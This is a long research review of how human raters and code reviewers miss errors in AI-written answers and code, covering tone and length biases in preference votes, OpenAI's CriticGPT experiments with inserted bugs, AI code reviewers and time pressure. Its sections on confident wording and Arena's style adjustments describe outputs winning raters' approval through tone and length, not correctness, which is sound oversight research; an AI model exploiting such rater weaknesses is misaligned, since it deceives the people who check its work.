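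Asked why they had missed errors, seven participants said that ChatGPT's explanations had seemed logical and insightful, and its solutions thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Yet a statistical test found no significant link between participants' self-rated expertise in a topic and their failure to identify the incorrect answer. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because a test on 56 pairs could have missed a sizeable effect and participants were allowed to skip the topics they knew least about.

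These interviews can't establish that style caused the preferences. People don't always know why they chose something, and ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in content as well as in tone and length. Participants also identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time even though the source was hidden, so their opinions of ChatGPT may have influenced their choices in either direction.

Readers also reject accepted answers when the alternative comes from Stack Overflow too. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), evaluators saw only the text of short questions that had exactly two answers. They judged the accepted answer better 66% of the time, almost the same rate as in Kabir and colleagues' study. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the questions and readers were different and the other Stack Overflow answer may sometimes have been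 just as good. Still, readers who disagree with an accepted answer a third of the time have not necessarily been misled by an AI's prose.

### Confident wording

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompts they gave to several language models. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive response, and another for a cautious and uncertain one. Paid online raters marked the errors in each response, and a separate group rated its overall quality. Because the instructions might also change the actual number of errors in a response, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

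The raters generally overlooked factual errors, but they overlooked more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. By the researchers' count, the cautious responses contained fewer factual errors than responses written without instructions about tone, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the raters reported more errors in them.

Hosking and colleagues asked raters to say whether a response contained errors, and its tone still influenced their judgments. A rater who prefers a fluent but incorrect answer may therefore have misjudged its correctness. This differs from knowingly preferring a clear answer with a small mistake to a muddled answer without one, which could be a sensible choice.

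Raters' general impressions of a response also seem to affect how they judge its accuracy. To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because good responses may simply sound more assertive. In a separate analysis, refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors had a much smaller effect, so a single score can hide them.

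In these tasks, the models summarised news articles, described products and wrote how-to guides. None of the tasks involved code, and the raters did not need any technical skill. Programmers can test code, unlike a product description, but a programming answer also makes claims that readers often take on trust, such as what a library function does. A confident tone could plausibly have the same effect there.

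### Length, formatting and tone in public votes

Websites that rank models by users' votes have collected far more comparisons than any experiment. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind one such site, Chatbot Arena, estimated the effect of style on its votes. The usual method gives each model a strength and predicts votes with the formula that reward models use for individual answers. LMSYS added a term for style. If the models have strengths a and b, the predicted chance that a user prefers model A's answer is

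1 / (1 + e^(b − a − gz)).

Here z is the length of A's answer minus the length of B's, divided by their combined length and then standardized. The weight g measures how strongly length is associated with winning. LMSYS estimated the strengths together with g and the weights for the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages.

In LMSYS's calculation, length had a weight of 0.249. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on this scale would win about 56% of the time. An answer that would win 65% of votes against a rival of equal length would win about 59% against a rival one unit longer. Formatting mattered much less once length was included, with weights between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

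Adjusting for style changed the rankings at the time considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth. But LMSYS cautioned that the analysis is observational. A longer answer may contain more useful material, so the adjustment may remove some real quality along with the style.

Much longer answers tend to win comparisons. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The average difference in Kabir and colleagues' study was only 53 tokens, so length alone probably explains little of the preference for ChatGPT there.

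Scale AI's users also tended to favour answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that they associated the wait with more careful work, though slower models may have given better answers. Zhuo and colleagues feared that users of their site for comparing programs would instead favour whichever model responded faster, so the site waits until both programs have finished and then shows them together.

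Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, later extended the analysis to emojis and emotional tone. In its *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This result is also observational, but developers have a reason to take advantage of such preferences. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta had not made it clear enough that the version of Llama 4 it entered was customised "to optimize for human preference". An experimental Llama 4 model was among those that dropped in the ranking when Arena adjusted for tone.

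It is uncertain how far these results apply to programming. Only 12.4% of the prompts in Scale AI's data were about coding, and many of the others were casual conversation, where a cheerful tone may be part of what the user wants. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that style affected web search answers differently from ordinary chat answers, so the site stopped applying its usual style adjustment to the search ranking. Style may also affect votes on code differently.

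### Rating style and correctness separately

More recent models still produce answers that many people find easier to read than an expert's. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) used 363 Stack Overflow questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify electronic circuits. For each question, participants compared the accepted human answer with one from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Qwen3.5 or DeepSeek-V4, in random order. They preferred the model's answer for readability in 58.3% of cases and the human answer in 35.1%, with the rest tied. These preferences don't measure correctness, but they suggest that a rater who judges correctness by readability would now usually favour the model.

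*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. It then tested a remedy, which was to score each quality separately instead of giving a single verdict. This significantly improved evaluations by language models, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those by crowdsourced human raters. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest this may be because a confident tone makes people notice fewer errors, which would raise their accuracy scores even when style is scored separately.

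Ten of the 12 participants in Kabir and colleagues' study stressed that people need to verify ChatGPT's answers before using them. To make checking easier, participants suggested adding links to official documentation and a way to run the code where the answer appears.

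## How often paid reviewers miss bugs inserted into generated code

To measure how many bugs people miss, researchers need code whose bugs they already know. McAleese and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers behind the `n_lists` example, paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. These reviewers had plenty of time and could run the code, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did.

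### Making the bugs

The contractors worked with real ChatGPT requests and answers. The researchers chose answers in which at least half the lines were Python, kept the largest block of code from each, and discarded the text around it. Reviewers therefore can't have missed bugs because of a fluent explanation like those in Kabir and colleagues' study.

A contractor edited the code to introduce a bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They then ran a critic model on the altered code three times. If it caught the bug every time, the contractor was supposed to replace the bug with a subtler one. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the critics and the research team to find. The researchers gave the contractors an updated critic twice during the project.

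Even if strictly enforced, the rule would have removed mostly blatant bugs, because a bug passed if the critic missed it at least once in three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability q on each attempt, the bug passes with probability 1 − q³. A bug caught half the time passes 87.5% of the time, and one caught nine times in ten still passes 27% of the time.

The paper's totals and averages imply that contractors altered about 7,300 programs for the critics' training data and held back others for testing. The altered programs were short, averaging 396 tokens.

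Inserting bugs takes work, but it makes reviews easier to grade. When raters compared two reviews of unaltered code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed more when they had a description of a known bug and could check whether each review mentioned it. Much of the unaltered code also has no serious bug, so it is of little use for testing whether a reviewer can find one.

### What the reviewers caught

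The reviewers were experienced Python programmers from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item and could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline items, but declined only 4%, usually because the item was broken or not in English. McAleese and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers ran the code.

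Other contractors then read each review alongside the description of the inserted bug and scored, from 1 to 7, whether the review had pointed out the bug. They did not know who or what had written the review, and nobody scored their own.

ChatGPT, prompted to write a critique, and CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained for the task, reviewed the same code. Both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The researchers show the catch rates in a bar chart without printing the percentages, so the ranking is clear but the human miss rate can only be estimated. Contractors also preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

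A review earned credit only for mentioning the inserted bug, not for reporting other real faults. The researchers found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the bug, so in this respect the scoring favoured the models, which wrote longer lists.

The rule about three attempts excluded bugs that a critic caught every time. This lowered the critics' measured success, but they still did better than the human reviewers. Training on similar inserted bugs gave CriticGPT an advantage, but ChatGPT also beat the reviewers without that training.

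McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform the models, but they consider these reviewers representative of the experienced contractors whose ratings trained ChatGPT. Those contractors are the relevant group for assessing the quality of training data.

### Why the reviewers missed them

McAleese and colleagues looked through the human reviews and concluded that three things explained most of the gap. They thought the most important was that the reviews were short. Despite having 50 minutes, people working without a model's help made fewer comments. The second was that some reviewers did not know the particular Python libraries the code used, and the third was that some of the bugs were hard to spot.

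This ranking is the researchers' judgment, which they didn't test with an experiment. Reviews could also be short because the reviewers missed bugs, since someone who has found nothing has little to write. People may hold back suspicions they can't confirm, whereas a model will list them. The reviewers raised far fewer false alarms than the models, which fits this explanation.

### Inserted bugs and natural errors

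McAleese and colleagues also collected natural errors from ChatGPT's training data, choosing programming answers that a rater had scored low and criticized for a clear fault. Reviews of these answers were more often comprehensive, meaning that they omitted no clear and severe problem, than reviews of code with inserted bugs. The natural errors were also less severe on average.

Neither the inserted bugs nor the natural errors show how often people miss the errors a model ordinarily makes. Contractors designed the inserted bugs to be hard to find, so reviewers probably miss them more often than ordinary errors. The natural errors bias the estimate downward, because a rater had already caught every one of them.

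A made-up example shows how large the second bias can be. Suppose a model makes 50 easy errors, which a rater has an 80% chance of catching, and 50 hard ones, which a rater has a 20% chance of catching. On average, a rater catches 40 easy errors and 10 hard ones, or 50% of the total. A second rater given only those 50 errors will catch about 32 of the easy ones and 2 of the hard ones, or 68%. The rate is higher only because most of the hard errors have dropped out of the sample. In general, if q is the chance that a rater catches a given error, the true rate is the average of q, while the rate on errors already caught once is the average of q² divided by the average of q. The rate on errors already caught is never lower than the true rate, and the gap grows as errors vary more in difficulty.

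The choice of inserted bugs also affected the critics. Before the researchers added a search step, CriticGPT had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural errors, that version could be less thorough than ChatGPT, which had not trained on inserted bugs. So a critic that is very good at finding inserted bugs may be worse at finding the bugs that models make.

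### How a critic model works

Before CriticGPT, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) described models that pointed out flaws in summaries. People found flaws much more often when they could see these critiques.

The researchers trained CriticGPT with RLHF. Its reward model learned from contractors' rankings of several critiques of the same program. For altered programs, the contractor who had inserted the bug ranked the critiques, and so knew which bug a good critique should mention.

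The search step comes at the time of use. The program makes the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it, generates four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and continues from those. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

r + λh,

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages, and λ sets how much extra comments count. A larger λ gives longer critiques that catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues usually chose a setting that gave about four comments per critique, and said they did not know which balance would be best for training.

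One of their examples concerns a request for a function that opens files, but only those inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer contained this check, slightly shortened here:

```python
safe = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
if not os.path.abspath(path).startswith(safe):
    raise FileAccessError("Access not allowed.")
```

The function `abspath` turns a path into its full form, and `startswith` then compares the first characters. This works on the inputs that a rater would probably try first:

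| Path requested | ChatGPT's code | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/notes.txt` | allows | allow |
| `/etc/passwd` | refuses | refuse |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | refuses | refuse |
| `/safedir_old/keys.txt` | allows | refuse |
| `/safedir/link`, a link to `/etc/passwd` | allows | refuse |

The fourth path begins with the right characters but is in a different directory. The fifth is inside the directory but leads out of it. CriticGPT's comment identified both problems and recommended comparing the paths with `os.path.commonpath`. That would fix the fourth case but not the fifth, because `commonpath` also compares only the text of the paths.

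The same critique contained weaker complaints, including one that the function might create vulnerabilities by opening files only for reading. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the other issues. A reviewer who receives such a critique has to decide which comments deserve attention.

### Working with a critic

McAleese and colleagues studied people and critics together by filling in a reviewer's form with CriticGPT's comments before the reviewer started. The reviewer could keep, edit or delete these comments and add others. Reviewers often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added their own.

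Contractors then compared the resulting critiques with others, without knowing their source. These are the results for natural errors:

| Comparison | First option preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The more common 95% intervals would be about twice as wide but would still exclude 50%. Two of the comparisons round to 63%. The paper's abstract gives that figure for CriticGPT against people, and OpenAI's announcement gives it for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. The announcement also says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That is how often another contractor preferred their critique, not how many more bugs they caught.

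People working with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. In these teams, the person mainly helped by removing errors. The models' critiques contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people's did, and the teams' critiques fell in between. For a given level of thoroughness, the teams raised fewer false alarms than any setting of CriticGPT alone.

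The critic's help can also mislead a reviewer who would otherwise have judged correctly. OpenAI reports that contractors sometimes made mistakes in their ratings after the critic reported problems that did not exist.

Critic models also found problems in work that human raters had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". Most of it was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

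The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported something, whereas the 6% apparently covers flawless-rated answers in general. The critic is therefore useful for deciding what to recheck, since rechecking 100 flagged answers would turn up about 24 poor ones, compared with about 6 in 100 others rechecked without critiques. But the percentages don't show that a critique makes a person four times as likely to notice a fault in the same answer. Some contractors may also have lowered a rating because a critique was persuasive, which can't be checked because the experiment had no independent record of which answers were flawed.

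Critiques written by a model did not significantly help contractors choose between two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that had passed all the tests and one that had failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, with or without a critique. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was uneven, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a passing solution, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. They also used an early critic without the search step, so a better one might have helped.

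### Do reviewers look beyond the AI's comments?

If reviewers with a critic rarely add comments, they may be searching less on their own. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) with 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals. The researchers inserted 48 faults into 12 small Java and Python programs. Most of the faults, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain. Only 22% of the Java faults and 36% of the Python faults changed what the program did.

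Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one, they had no review to start from. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4. In the third, they started from a complete list of the inserted faults, written by the researchers and rephrased by ChatGPT. The developers believed this list also came from an AI. They could run every program and its basic tests. The analysis covered 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

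Developers who worked from scratch and those who started from GPT-4's review both found a median of 50% of the inserted faults. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the faults on average. If developers who started from those reviews had searched as well as they did from scratch, and their findings had been independent of GPT-4's, the combined reviews would have contained about 71% of the faults, since both would have missed only 29% (58% × 50%).

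The shortfall may have arisen because GPT-4 and the developers tended to find the same easy faults, or because the developers stopped looking for others once they had a list. The locations of their comments support the second explanation. The reviews written from scratch covered 484 distinct lines in total, while those that began with GPT-4's review covered 371. Each developer commented on a similar amount of code in both conditions, but those with GPT-4's review tended to comment on the same places as one another.

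GPT-4's list omitted some serious bugs. For example, it did not mention that one program used base 8 to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16), so 255 would have become 377 instead of FF. A single run could have exposed this bug, but inputs from 0 to 7 would have given the right output.

The developers considered most of GPT-4's comments valid and kept 89% of them on average. Their final reviews listed more problems than those written from scratch (11.8 against 7.7), but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the inserted faults an average of 2.2, the other problems that people found by themselves 1.8, and those that GPT-4 added 1.6.

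GPT-4's review didn't save time either. Reviews took 42 minutes on average from scratch and 56 with GPT-4's comments, though the difference could be due to chance. Developers given the complete list were no faster, averaging 57 minutes, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. But their reviews usually included every inserted fault.

After adjustment for experience and type of fault, the odds of finding a fault were almost exactly the same with GPT-4's review as without it, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double. Tufano and colleagues warn that their experiment may have been too small to detect real effects. It also had no condition in which the review comments were deliberately wrong, so the high rate at which developers kept comments doesn't show that they would have accepted false ones.

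Existing comments can also draw reviewers' attention to bugs. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which 85 practitioners and students reviewed code with or without existing comments. The comments helped them find specific kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

A recommendation to accept or reject a change could influence reviewers more than a list of comments. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, participants followed GPT-4o's recommendations on real changes 89% of the time when these came with a moderate amount of explanation, but following a recommendation is good only when it is correct.

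Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers finish their own inspection before seeing an AI's comments. This would keep their search independent, but it takes longer and developers may not like it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a trial of two tools at WirelessCar. One showed an AI review at the start, and the other let developers ask for help as they went. Developers generally preferred the AI review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

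### What AI reviewers miss

What an AI reviewer misses matters more when people do less searching themselves. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) gave GitHub's AI reviewer code with known security flaws. It frequently missed critical flaws, including ones that let an attacker insert commands into a database query, and commented mostly on style and spelling.

AI and human reviewers also tend to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 proposed changes with earlier reviews by people. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements people had suggested. It also raised many new points, about 40% of which were meaningful. Using both could therefore be valuable, provided people still do their own review.

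*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT, which, unlike CriticGPT, can search a whole codebase and run the code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users.

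Trębacz and her colleagues deliberately made it report less than it could. They reason that people will stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so a comment should appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. If p is the chance that the comment is right, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the harm from a false alarm, the net benefit is

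pS − V − (1 − p)F.

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment on a bug that would take an hour to fix later is worth showing if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. For a bug that would take 10 minutes to fix, the threshold is 75%. A tool tuned this way deliberately leaves out many minor or uncertain bugs, so a lack of comments doesn't mean it found nothing suspicious.

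When a model checks code during training, Trębacz and colleagues give priority to catching as many mistakes as possible and tolerate more false alarms, since no developer has to read each one. CriticGPT fell between this use and checking code for developers, because contractors had to read its comments to produce training data.

At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Open-source developers seem to act on AI suggestions less often. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. Developers in those projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because an author can change code in response to a comment without using the reviewer's suggested code. Neither percentage measures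 how many bugs the reviewers failed to mention.

Some AI reviewers also reject working code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tended to criticise correct programs too much, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. Practitioners surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported problems including overly long comments, too many comments, and important issues that the AI missed.

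Recent models still often miss hard faults. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could write and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort, and more effort helped. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, the lowest rate for any model at any level.

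Over all nine combinations, the models accepted wrong changes in 290 of 495 cases (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). Acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that a change was correct by about 1.56, close to the 1.45 for human readers in Kaufman and colleagues' survey. However, the tasks were too different to rank the models against the human readers. Shen and colleagues had chosen wrong changes that already passed tests, and for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

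Trębacz and colleagues see a serious risk that teams will rely too much on the reviewer and could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee. They report that fewer changes at OpenAI have needed bug fixes after approval, but give no figures. They also measured how many known problems their reviewer could find in OpenAI's own code. An earlier AI reviewer had reported these problems and a person had confirmed them, so the test has the same bias as McAleese and colleagues' natural errors, which also leave out problems that nobody had caught.

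## What time limits and unfamiliar code do to error detection

The reviewers OpenAI paid had about 50 minutes for each short program and still missed many bugs, sometimes because they did not know the libraries. Many raters get far less time and judge code from projects they have never seen. Hurry and unfamiliarity both seem likely to make people miss more errors, but the evidence is patchy because few researchers have deliberately varied either factor. More often, they have recorded how fast people read, or studied people who all had the same time limit or were all new to the code.

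### What a hurried reader leaves out

Some ways of checking code take much longer than others. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, used the following function in an experiment on code review. According to its documentation, customers at levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount and those at level 5 or above get 25%. The code is slightly shortened here:

```java
double discountRate = 0;
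if (membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5) { discountRate = 0.1; }
if (membershipLevel >= 5) { discountRate = 0.25; }
return discountRate;
```

| What the reader does | What the reader finds |
|---|---|
| Looks for discounts of 10% and 25% | both are there |
| Traces a customer at level 3 | 10%, correct |
| Traces a customer at level 6 | 25%, correct |
| Traces a customer at level 2 | no discount, but should be 10% |

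The first check takes a few seconds, and a reader in a hurry may well stop there. Tracing values, searching for a counterexample, and looking up what a library function does all take longer. Most lines are fine, so these checks usually find nothing, which also makes them tempting to skip.

Research on other tasks is consistent with this. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, describes an experiment on software purchasing in which people under time pressure concentrated on higher-level topics, while the others spent more effort on details. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* summarises eye-tracking experiments in which reviewers tended to read the whole program once before examining particular lines. Those who spent too little time on this first pass took longer to find the defect. Reviewers in a hurry may skip or shorten the first pass, but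 this may not save time.

According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), the known effects of tight deadlines and long review queues include hasty inspection, approval with little more than "looks good to me", and changes that nobody reviews.

### Reading speed and errors found

The best-known speed limit for reading code is 200 lines an hour, recommended in the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work and log their time and defects. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tested this limit on two sets of records, covering 371 and 246 programs. Reviews at or below that speed caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs. Speed still predicted the share of defects caught after the researchers accounted for developers' ability.

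At 200 lines an hour, a rater would need an hour to compare two 100-line answers, and could still miss almost half of the defects if the detection figure carried over.

However, these developers chose how fast to read, so the slower readers may have been more careful in other ways, or may have slowed down because they had noticed something wrong. The developers were also reviewing code they had just written, so they knew exactly what it was for.

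*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) found a similar pattern among people reading a stranger's code. The 50 participants, nearly all professionals, used a web browser to review three changes to a text editor. The changes contained 22 bugs, most of which the researchers had inserted. Participants could take as long as they liked, and the time they took predicted the number of bugs they found better than experience or any other factor the researchers measured. Each additional 15 minutes was associated with finding about one more bug.

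Cause and effect are hard to separate here too. Motivated people both read for longer and look harder, and writing up a bug takes time. The same problem affects the response times in Kaufman and colleagues' survey of assertions, where people spent longer on the incorrect assertions they rejected.

Participants in Baum and colleagues' study also sped up, spending an average of 30 minutes on the first of two large code changes and 21 minutes on the second. The average number of bugs they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. The researchers randomised which change came first, so the difference isn't due to the code. But tiredness or boredom could have reduced both the time spent and the number of bugs found.

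Reviewers who spend more time don't always find more errors. *Review Time as Predictor for the Quality of Model Inspections* describes an experiment in which longer reviews didn't find more defects, though the participants were checking design models rather than code. The experiment looked at quick inspections by novices, who may not know how to use extra time. The book chapter *A Developer Does a Little Code Review* presents data in which people's ability to find defects dropped sharply after 60 to 90 minutes in one sitting.

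### Experiments that impose time pressure

To measure the effect of hurry, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), in *Time Pressure*, imposed it on some of 54 students and not on others, though the students reviewed written requirements rather than code. They read specifications for a cash machine and an online shop, wrote test cases for each, and listed faults such as contradictions or missing rules. A missing rule might be what happens when the cash machine runs out of money.

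Most students did one session under time pressure and one without it. To create the pressure, the researchers multiplied the students' course credit for their performance by a number that shrank with every minute. It was 1.8 after 5 minutes, 1 after 45 and 0.2 after 85. They chose this over a fixed deadline because a deadline would have barely affected fast workers and might have made slow ones give up.

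| Average per student | Under time pressure | Without time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Faults found per hour | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Score for test cases | 23.61 | 23.50 |

These averages imply that students took roughly 45 minutes under time pressure and a little over an hour without it. Under pressure, they took about a third less time, found 9% fewer faults, and wrote equally good test cases.

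The 9% drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), but the experiment doesn't show that time pressure is harmless, because the margin of error runs from a moderate loss to a small gain. A second analysis, which accounted for the difference between the two specifications, gave stronger but still inconclusive evidence of a loss (p = 0.07). *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* overstates the result by listing the experiment as showing that pressure reduced the number of defects found.

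Students who spent longer found more faults, but those who felt more rushed did not find fewer. Mäntylä and colleagues conclude that pressure makes people find fewer faults only by shortening the work, not by making them worse at it. That is plausible for pressure this mild, where students could decide when to stop, but a rater whose task closes after ten minutes can't. Writing test cases may also have limited the effect of pressure, since it forced the students to read closely.

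Time pressure may hurt less experienced people more. Students who had worked in the software industry found more faults under pressure (4.8 against 4.2), while students without that experience found fewer (4.1 against 5.1). Comparing students by reviewing experience showed the same pattern. Neither result was statistically significant, but Mäntylä and colleagues cite a similar one from chess, in which the quality of moves fell less for masters than for weaker players when time was short.

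An earlier experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen on manual software testing did find a clear loss. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* reports that testers under time pressure found fewer defects in total but more per hour. Mäntylä and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment's conditions weren't equal for the two groups.

Whether hurrying reviewers is worthwhile depends on what the reviews are for. At the speeds in the requirements experiment, ten hours would allow about 14 hurried reviews, which would find 59 faults in total, or about 9 unhurried ones, which would find 43. A company that wants to find as many faults as possible across many documents would do better with hurried reviews. If each review decides whether a particular program is labelled correct, the number of faults missed per program matters more. More raters per program help only if they miss different things, and hurried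 raters may all skip the same slow checks.

### Why one time limit tells us little

Many studies of raters give everyone the same time limit. Kabir and colleagues' participants had 20 minutes for up to eight pairs of answers, and the raters in an experiment by Wen and colleagues on the effects of RLHF had ten minutes per program. Because no group had a different limit, these studies can't show that the short time caused the errors, although readers often attribute them to it.

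Results from a single time limit don't show how much the limit contributed to raters' errors or to the difference between models. Suppose that raters with ten minutes accept 40% of one model's incorrect programs and 60% of another's. With thirty minutes, they might accept the same percentages, in which case the extra time didn't help. They might accept 20% and 40%, in which case the shorter limit caused many of the errors but none of the difference between the models. Or they might accept 30% of both, in which case the shorter limit caused the entire difference.

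To separate the effect of a time limit from the effect of unfamiliar code, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to different limits and have them judge the same programs. Reporting how much time raters used would also help. If most finished in six minutes, a ten-minute limit probably made little difference.

Reviewers in McAleese and colleagues' study missed many bugs in 50-minute reviews, so people can miss many bugs even when they aren't rushed. The same reviewers might still have missed more in ten minutes.

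### What a newcomer to the code doesn't know

Some errors are invisible to anyone who sees only the code in front of them. One of the bugs in Baum and colleagues' experiment is a good example. The text editor displays files in a table, and the change was supposed to let users drag its columns into a new order. When a user moves a column, this method (slightly shortened) passes the news on:

```java
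public void columnMoved(TableColumnModelEvent e) {
    model.columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());
}
```

Nothing looks wrong here. But the method it calls is in another file, and begins like this:

```java
protected void columnMoved(int from, int to) {
```

The call passes the new position first and the old one second, but the method takes them in the opposite order. Each piece is reasonable on its own. Someone who works on the editor might remember the method's order, but a newcomer has to look it up and can do so only if the file that defines the method is available.

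A newcomer may also not know the project's conventions. If a shop's software stores all prices in cents, a new function that returns dollars can be correct by itself and still charge customers the wrong amount. Other parts of the program may depend on a function's odd behaviour, so making the function more sensible can break them.

Unfamiliar libraries can also hide errors. In Python, `names = names.sort()` looks like a natural way to sort a list, but `sort` rearranges the existing list and returns `None`, so `names` ends up as `None`. Most Python programmers know this, but nobody knows the equivalent facts about thousands of less common libraries.

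The reasons behind unfamiliar code are perhaps the hardest thing to recover, because often nobody wrote them down. For example, a program may pause for half a second before a request because another company's server rejects requests that arrive too quickly. To a reviewer who doesn't know this, the pause may look like waste, and a model that removes it will seem to have tidied the code.

Larger tasks combine several of these gaps. In *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026), participants had to modify a program built for the study, with 35,000 lines in 227 files. A complete solution required changing five files and dealing with an outdated library feature, which participants learned about from an error message when they ran the program. All of them were new to the code, and the experiment varied only whether they could use ChatGPT. It therefore tests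 AI help with unfamiliar code, but can't show how much the unfamiliarity hurt their performance.

### Does knowing the code help people find errors?

The experiment by Oertel and colleagues described earlier comes closer to varying familiarity itself. Its participants found far more of the inserted bugs in methods they had written than in methods they had never seen. But most code review falls between these two cases: the reviewer knows the project but didn't write the code in question and can't remember its exact wording.

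Field studies cover that middle ground, though they measure errors less directly. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, and classified hundreds of review comments. Participants said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Understanding the code and the change was central to the work.

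Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, examined 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects, using a program they had trained to predict whether a comment was useful to the change's author. The share of a reviewer's comments that were useful rose steeply during the reviewer's first year at Microsoft and then levelled off. This may be because new employees are getting to know the code, but they are also learning what kind of comment their colleagues appreciate.

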